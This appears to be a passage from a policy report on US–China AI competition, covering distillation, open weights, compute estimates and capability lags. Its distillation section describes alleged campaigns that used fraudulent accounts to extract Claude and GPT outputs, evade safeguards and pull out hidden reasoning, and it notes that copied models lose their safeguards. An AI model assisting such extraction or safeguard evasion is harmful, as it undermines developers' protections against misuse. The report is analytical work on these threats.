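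The shortage is easier to see in V4's prices. At launch, DeepSeek said V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Baptista. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once large systems built from Huawei's Ascend 950 became widely available in the second half of the year.

In August DeepSeek raised its prices instead. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) reports that the price of a million V4-Pro output tokens during Chinese office hours rose from 6 yuan to 27 yuan. The 1,100% increase applied only to input that DeepSeek had already processed and stored. Prices at other times are half as high. DeepSeek (2026) presented this as a way for customers to schedule their work more flexibly.

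The increase partly reversed an earlier cut. New input now costs 9 yuan (about $1.30) per million tokens at peak times, compared with $1.74 when the preview came out in April. So the August prices don't prove that the shortage had worsened since the launch. But charging double during office hours suggests that DeepSeek lacked the capacity to meet demand then.

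## Copying capability through distillation and open weights

A developer that is short of chips can also build on someone else's model. It can train its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation, or download a model whose developer has published the trained parameters (the weights). Both methods save a lot of compute, but it is less clear whether they also help the developer overtake one bound by approval requirements.

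### How distillation saves compute

In its classic form, distillation trains a weaker "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. Companies rarely share those probabilities with rivals. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs only the teacher's written answers. The student's developer collects difficult questions, has the teacher answer them and can discard any answers that fail a check. It then adjusts the student to make the remaining answers more probable, by reducing

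loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token.

The student model saves compute because it doesn't have to search for good answers. With reinforcement learning, most attempts at a hard problem fail, but a teacher model's answers give the student examples of reasoning that has already worked.

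DeepSeek tested this in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them showing R1's reasoning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with reinforcement learning. The scores are the share of problems each model solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students.

| Model | Parameters | Training method | Score |
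|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | Distillation from R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and each was used twice, distilling into the 32-billion-parameter student took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A cluster of 758 H100s, the limit for unlicensed rentals abroad, could do that in about an hour and a half. But distillation takes so little compute only when the developer already has a capable model to start from, and Alibaba had already used more than 2,000 times as much to pre-train the student.

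Distillation also needs little data. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research in which small, high-quality sets of examples were often enough. But a better teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) reports that small students can find a very sophisticated teacher harder to imitate, and proposes adapting the teacher to the student, which a company secretly copying a rival's model can't do.

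### The accusations of 2026

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it to copy a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this in a memo to a House committee, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three, redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

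Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusations to seven companies and gave much larger figures:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
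| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. In an earlier letter to lawmakers, which Lawfare describes, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges that took place between 22 April and 5 June. The September total works out to more than twice as many exchanges a day. Either the campaign grew after that period or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

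These figures measure traffic, which is only a rough guide to how much capability anyone copied. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

US officials have made similar accusations. The White House said in an April memo that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

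OpenAI followed on 30 September with an account of a July campaign that it linked partly to people associated with Moonshot. The campaign peaked at about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said the attempts were not necessarily successful.

PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander". Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) argues that American companies are presenting a widely accepted industry technique as theft.

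Outsiders have been able to check very little of this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. In October, anonymous sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data supporting this claim. Independent researchers did confirm that outsiders could extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models in early July. Their method stopped working after they reported it. Their result shows that such copying was possible but does not identify who did it.

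Large-scale copying probably took place, since several developers and three US agencies describe the same pattern, although Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. How much the copying contributed to Chinese models is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify this contribution.

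Anthropic argues that the copying strengthens the case for export controls, because distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. But the copying step needs few of them. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on all of them would take about 1% of the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro. The argument is stronger for the stages before and after copying, since a developer still needs many chips to pre-train a strong student model and to serve customers.

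Better defenses may help more. In October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut data extraction from its models by 90% to 99%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Anthropic also admitted that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the safeguards. Even a 99% cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

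### Can a copier overtake the original?

There is a mathematical reason to think that imitation alone can't make a student better than its teacher. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the loss is lowest when the student gives each token the same probability as the teacher does, so a perfect student would reproduce the teacher's mistakes too. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* likewise says that distillation imposes a "performance ceiling" on the student. None of the distilled models in the table above matched R1, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

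The ceiling applies to pure imitation, and developers rarely rely on imitation alone. If a teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten and the developer trains the student on only the correct answers, the student may learn to solve it more reliably than the teacher. This works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. A developer can also combine teachers with different strengths. Anthropic says Zhipu did something similar when it collected answers from another American company's top model and had Claude grade them.

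After distillation, the follower can also run its own reinforcement learning, starting near the level of capability that the leader paid to reach. DeepSeek reported that applying reinforcement learning to its distilled models brought significant further gains, but it did not publish the scores.

A newer experiment, *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), combined the two methods and produced a student that matched its teacher but didn't surpass it. The smaller student averaged 58.96%, and its teacher, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, averaged 58.98%. With an equally accurate teacher that reasoned more briefly, the student reached only 56.88%. The method uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to individual tokens, which a company copying a closed model usually can't see. The experiment is also too small to rule out a student surpassing its teacher after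 a longer run of reinforcement learning.

The limits of imitation don't apply when a lagging developer uses a rival's model to help with research, because the developer could discover something the rival hasn't. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new model designs.

Distillation mainly brings a follower close to the leader's latest public model. To go further, the follower has to do its own training, and chips still matter for that. A long pause by the leader would be dangerous. If copying takes three months and the leader releases nothing new for nine months, the follower has six months to improve on the copy.

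A follower can't query a model that its developer hasn't released. Anthropic saw attempts to distill its generally available models, but none to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the public. A pre-release review therefore delays copying by as much as it delays the release, unless the developer lets many outsiders use the model in the meantime. For example, if the review takes six months and copying takes three, a follower would have its copy nine months after the developer finished the model.

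This protection disappears if another company releases an equally good model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. An unconstrained American competitor that releases its models without review could therefore both overtake a developer that needs approval and give every other follower a model to copy.

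### Open weights

A competitor that uses an open-weight model does not have to train its own. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of 20 H100s. The model needs some more memory for the text it is processing, but two or three dozen chips are enough to run a copy. Adapting the model also takes little compute. Training it on another billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 16 minutes on 758 H100s. DeepSeek's pre-training took about 33,000 times as much compute.

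Chip controls limit how many copies of a model someone can run much more than they limit access to its capabilities. This applies to unconstrained competitors everywhere, because a start-up in India or California can download the same open weights as one in Shanghai.

An open model can also be the student in distillation. DeepSeek's experiment began with open models from Alibaba and Meta, which had already paid for the pre-training. A developer that trains an open model on a rival's answers can avoid most of the cost of both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

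Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. DeepSeek's own report puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so the true lag may be longer than the lag in test scores. Still, if an open model matches each advance within three months, anyone could probably download an equivalent before a six-month review ended, provided the model under review was no better than those already on sale.

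The lag between closed and open models might grow if every leading developer had to wait for approval. Epoch AI measured the lag while closed models were on sale and open developers could learn from them. If distillation is a large part of why the lag is short, open models would fall further behind without new closed models to copy. Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag.

Open weights are especially hard to reconcile with controls on dangerous capabilities. CNN Chile reports that a US government testing center, CAISSI, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, and that Anthropic found users could easily get around the model's safeguards. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher model's safeguards, and Anthropic says its experiments show that it can pass on dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges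 contain little about those subjects.

### Controls on weights and on Chinese open models

The AI Diffusion Rule would have been the first US export control on model weights. It would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to most countries. It exempted open-weight models, so it would not have stopped an American developer from publishing a frontier model. BIS formally repealed the unenforced rule in November 2026, National Law Review reports. The repeal changed little in practice, but it left the United States without an export control specifically for model weights.

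A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls are most likely to work if they apply before publication, but the United States has little power over when a Chinese company publishes.

US officials have instead considered making Chinese models harder for Americans to use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes discussions in July about procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List the year before, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that it had still not done so by mid-October. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to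 AI chips* (Singh) cites a source at a Chinese AI company who suggested that lawmakers could make it illegal to download and deploy the models. Nvidia opposes restrictions on open models, which create demand for its chips. Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington restricts Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

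A ban could stop unconstrained American companies from building products on Chinese models, and it might reduce Chinese developers' revenue. But the weights would still be available in other countries, where developers could use them without American chips or anyone's approval.

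## How much computing power Chinese developers have and how far behind they are

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers could use about 14% of the world's AI computing power, counting smuggled chips and chips they rented abroad. Since 2023, their best models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The evidence for both gaps is fairly good, but the evidence on how much of either gap the export controls caused is much weaker.

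### Adding up the channels

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count covers every channel and comes to 2.8 million H100e. Epoch AI has published two narrower figures. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's import data, which combine customs records with domestic production, suggest that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates and shows which channels Epoch AI's figures include.

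| Channel | H100e | Share of 20 million worldwide | In Epoch AI's 5%? | In Epoch AI's 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 2.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 3.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | 1.0% | No | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 2.3% | No | Perhaps some |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 5.1% | No | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 14% | | |

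The figures are consistent, but they cover different sets of chips. Legal imports and Huawei chips make up 5.8% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's figure for ownership. That match isn't independent evidence, because ChinaTalk took both numbers from Epoch AI's data. Adding other Chinese chips and smuggled chips raises the share to 9%, or 10% with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling. Customs records may include some smuggled servers, since China recorded imports from Malaysia that Malaysia did not record as exports.

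The remaining difference comes from rented compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia counts as Oracle's. Ownership figures therefore understate how much compute Chinese developers can use and overstate how much is available to American developers.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. It adds up the four channels' low ends and, separately, their high ends, as if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

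ChinaTalk's figures from November 2026 imply that China's total has since doubled, to about 6 million H100e. But the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would have passed 50 million by November. China's share would then be about 12%, slightly lower than before.

### Checking the total against demand

A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen the first estimate, estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs need and also got 2.8 million H100e.

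The calculation starts with the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running constantly to serve users. Business customers account for about 50,000 of those, while 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 between them. Deployed chips are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so serving users requires about 431,000 H100e. Training adds 128,000, for a total of 558,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve:

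558,000 / 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the share of chips assumed to be in use. A 30% share gives a total of 1.9 million H100e and a 10% share gives 5.6 million, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. The calculation also seems to correct for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Only about 271,000 H100e are running at an average moment, including 34,000 for training. If that 271,000 is 20% of the fleet, the total is about 1.4 million.

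A reader of the first ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit. The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The supply-side total is therefore plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a million in either direction.

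### Which developers could afford a frontier run

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of it serves cloud customers, search and advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. To count contenders, it is more useful to know how much compute each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for December 2025:

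| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

All of China had only about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, and that compute was divided among many companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so there is no good figure for the strongest Chinese developer to use in the lead-time formula. If that developer had a quarter of China's compute, OpenAI would have 2.5 times as much as it did, and OpenAI's lead at g = 6 would be about six months. If it had a tenth, OpenAI would have six times as much and a lead of about a year.

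ByteDance probably has the most computing power of the Chinese developers, mainly through rented chips. Tracked sites in Johor and Batam added 700,000 H100e in the first ten months of 2026. If ByteDance used half of that, it gained more than half as much computing power as xAI had at the end of 2025. Alibaba and Tencent also rent large clusters. Before the November 2026 rule on rentals, each of the three could plausibly have gathered 100,000 H100e for a single training run.

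A developer that relies on Chinese chips would need much longer to train a model on the same number of chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used, so Tech Buzz China assumed 35 trillion tokens, which puts K3's pre-training at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels that estimate speculative. At the same rate, the Huawei cluster would need almost three years for a run of that size.

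The final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute, so a developer also needs its cluster for many months of experiments. Counting chips in H100e overstates how well Huawei's chips train models. Tech Buzz China estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has five times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 950DT but eight to ten times its training performance. On that basis, the 900,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count would train models about as fast as 450,000 to 560,000 H100e of Nvidia chips.

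ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate is that Chinese developers together had 298 million H100e-hours for training in 2025. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, that comes to about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI thinks xAI used for Grok 3 alone. The estimate is partly circular, since the analyst scaled it up from V3's training run and would have missed any much larger Chinese run.

The number of Chinese contenders also seems to be falling. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that exhibitors at a Shanghai conference showed far fewer AI models than the year before, when they showed more than 100. The drop may reflect weak sales as well as a lack of chips.

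### How far behind the models are

Training compute is a poor guide to how good a model is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into a single score. The table uses Epoch AI's data to compare four models from the second half of 2025.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
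| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November | 4.2 × 10^24 (likely) | 145.1 |

Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only 2.4 points higher. Grok 4 also scored lower than GPT-5, which took an eighth as much compute. A later release date, better methods, distillation and tuning the model to well-known tests could all have helped Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

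Every model that set a new ECI record between 2023 and December 2025 was American. Chinese models took four to 14 months to catch up, with an average of seven. The lag of a single model is much less certain than the average. The 90% interval for Qwen3-Max's ECI score runs from 139.8, roughly the level of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, to 153.2, above the level of GPT-5.2 in December.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, uses a method from educational testing. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

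p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its ability scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If V4-Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

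CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking earlier, in November 2025, but did not estimate its lag in months. CAISI considered it the best Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. It scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but only 40% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

The lag may have shrunk since. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That comparison isn't between countries, but several of the strongest open models, including Moonshot's K3, are Chinese. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's early review, reports that K3 ranked third on one independent index a day after it was announced in July. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Zhipu's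 GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index in October, was six to seven months behind.

The lead that an approval-bound developer can count on is the time a follower needs to reach the developer's current level, which can differ from these lags. If the leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year and the follower's sixfold, a lag of eight months corresponds to a lead of almost ten, and a lag of four months to a lead of about five. A six-month review would then be safe in the first case but too long in the second.

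### Why tests can understate the lag

The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report put V4-Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The difference between that and CAISI's eight months comes largely from which tests each used. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| High school mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
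| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Both models answered almost every question in the mathematics contests correctly, so those contests can't show which model is better. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train specifically for the skills that popular tests measure. V4-Pro did much worse on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench, which are harder to prepare for because they aren't public.

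CAISI's result is more persuasive because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also ran V4-Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores. But CAISI belongs to the department that administers the export controls, and the lag it estimated depends on weighting the five fields equally. A user who mainly needed mathematics would notice almost no lag.

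Tests of public models can also miss part of a developer's lead, because the developer may finish a model months before releasing it. An approval process would make this distortion worse. If reviewers held an American model back for six months and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, the measured lag would shrink by up to six months even if neither side's research had changed pace.

### The chips behind recent Chinese models

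DeepSeek disclosed which chips it used to train V3, but the hardware behind later models is less well documented.

Tech Buzz China points out that reports of DeepSeek training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips could refer to compute-intensive pre-training or to the lighter post-training that follows. According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting that the company had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Tech Buzz China calculates that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but sees no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

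The strongest example of a large model trained on Chinese chips is LongCat 2.0, which Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 of them. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 FLOP. Meituan also says the chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B. The run would take about 33 days on that many 910Bs, so Meituan's claim is consistent with these figures, though nobody outside the company can verify it. LongCat also performs below the leading models, so it doesn't show that Chinese chips are enough for a frontier run.

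Several sources claim that Chinese developers train their best models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The evidence is mostly indirect. Graylin, reporting on conversations with unnamed practitioners in Shanghai, writes that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips "accessed through offshore partners", but he doesn't link specific models to specific data centers. ChinaTalk's demand-side article assumes that Chinese training clusters include smuggled Blackwells, but offers no evidence for a specific model. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese AI companies still rely on Nvidia. ByteDance, for example, wanted an engineer to improve performance with Nvidia's CUDA software, but job postings don't show which chips a company has or where they are.

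Using a banned chip is also not necessarily illegal, since renting one abroad was usually lawful before November 2026. The House committee concluded that DeepSeek developed a model with restricted Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek could have bought H800s before they were restricted. To show that a model was trained on smuggled chips, investigators would need something like purchase records or serial numbers, along with evidence that the training run used those machines. The serial numbers of the rack in Shanghai proved that it had been diverted, but didn't show which model was trained on it.

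It therefore seems likely that some recent Chinese models used Blackwells abroad. Claims that a named model depended on smuggled ones remain unproven.

### What holds Chinese developers back

Chinese developers often say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has blamed export bans rather than money, and the company cited limited compute when it set V4-Pro's launch price. Practitioners who met with Graylin and colleagues described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". They complained about the engineering time needed to adapt models to Chinese chips. Several said that developers short of compute do less safety testing. They have a motive to say this because they want the controls lifted, but their claim fits the experiment in which participants who fell behind took more risks.

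The main rival explanation is that Chinese developers have less money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI, or roughly $10 billion a year. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter.

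Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu spend over half their money on compute, and that both spend two to three times their revenue. If all six companies spent 2.5 times their AI revenue and half of that went to compute, they would spend about $12.5 billion a year, a seventh of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total. The United States also has about seven times as much compute as China, going by Epoch AI's import data. A shortage of money could therefore produce a gap of about that size without any export controls.

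However, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for chips with money from their other businesses, and they have tried to buy far more than they received. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Even at $20,000 each, those would cost $68 billion. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to receive only part of what they requested. But buyers on the unofficial market were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, which is hard to explain if money was the only limit. The shortage of chips is probably the main limit on the large companies, while start-ups lack both chips and money.

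The two explanations are also connected, because a company without enough chips has to turn customers away or charge them more, as DeepSeek does during office hours, and so earns less. But Graylin reports that text and general assistants bring in little revenue within China, where only video generation sells well, and lifting the controls wouldn't change what Chinese customers are willing to pay for.

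A lack of talent looks like a weaker explanation. Moonshot came within a few points of Grok 4 with about 1% of the training compute, which would be surprising for a company short of good engineers. Distillation may account for part of that result, so it isn't conclusive.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has observed how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls. The controls began in October 2022 and Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it includes no period before them. The average lag of seven months reflects partial controls, because Chinese companies could still buy H800s for the first year and later rented restricted chips abroad. More recently Beijing has also kept American chips out, and any effect of its policy is mixed with the effect of the US controls.

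Mistral, a French company, could buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached four months earlier. Unrestricted access to chips was not enough to put Mistral ahead of DeepSeek. Because this rough comparison uses one model from a company with its own budget and goals, it doesn't show how much better DeepSeek would have done with the same access.

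If Chinese companies had received all 3.4 million chips they applied for, and each was worth one H100e, their compute would have risen from 2.8 to 6.2 million H100e. Using the lead-time formula with g = 6, that would have shortened the American lead by about five months. Open sales of Blackwells could have shortened it more. The effect would have been smaller if the companies could not have paid for or installed that many chips.

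A better estimate would start with how much compute each Chinese developer has, including what it rents, rather than a national total. Researchers could then compare developers that lost access to chips with similar ones that didn't. DeepSeek, for example, had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans of 2025, while Alibaba and ByteDance moved training abroad. Researchers would also need regular results from tests that developers can't prepare for, and the dates when models finished training as well as their release dates.

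The November 2026 rule on rentals could help test whether the controls are holding Chinese developers back, once its license deadline for existing services passes in February 2027. If the companies that rely most on rented chips then fall further behind, while those with their own chips do not, that would be much stronger evidence that the controls work than the present lag is. The effect may take a year or more to appear, because models released in early 2027 will have been trained on chips rented before the deadline.

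## Competitors that export controls do not reach

An American developer waiting for approval is likely to lose its lead to another American company before a Chinese one catches up, and US export controls do not limit American rivals. Rules that govern computing power wherever it is could cover these rivals too, but most such rules are only proposals.

### How quickly the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. At that rate, it would change hands three or four times during a six-month review.

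These figures count models rather than companies, so they exaggerate how quickly a developer loses its lead. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro. A more useful measure is how long rivals took to match a particular model. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show this for GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Time after GPT-5.2 Pro |
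|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 8 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 10 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 17 weeks |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 23 weeks |

Two American rivals passed GPT-5.2 Pro within ten weeks, and Meta matched it within four months. Alibaba's model was still 1.5 points short after more than five months. The scores are uncertain by several points, so Alibaba may have matched it by then, but its delay fits the seven-month average lag of Chinese models. The American company xAI also trailed, with Grok 4.3 Beta scoring only 148.9 in April 2026.

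The leading American developers are close together partly because they have similar amounts of compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.1 times as much as Google DeepMind and 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. At g = 6, the lead-time formula gives OpenAI a lead of about three weeks over Google DeepMind and two and a half months over Anthropic.

### Who else has to wait

How long an approval process can safely take therefore depends on who else has to go through one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make rough guesses about what would happen if whole countries stopped, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. The first row below comes from the ECI comparison and the others from their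 guesses.

| Who is bound | Nearest unconstrained competitor | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| One American developer | Another American developer | 2 to 3 months |
| All American developers | A Chinese developer | About 6 months |
| All American and Chinese developers | A developer in a third country | Perhaps 2 years |

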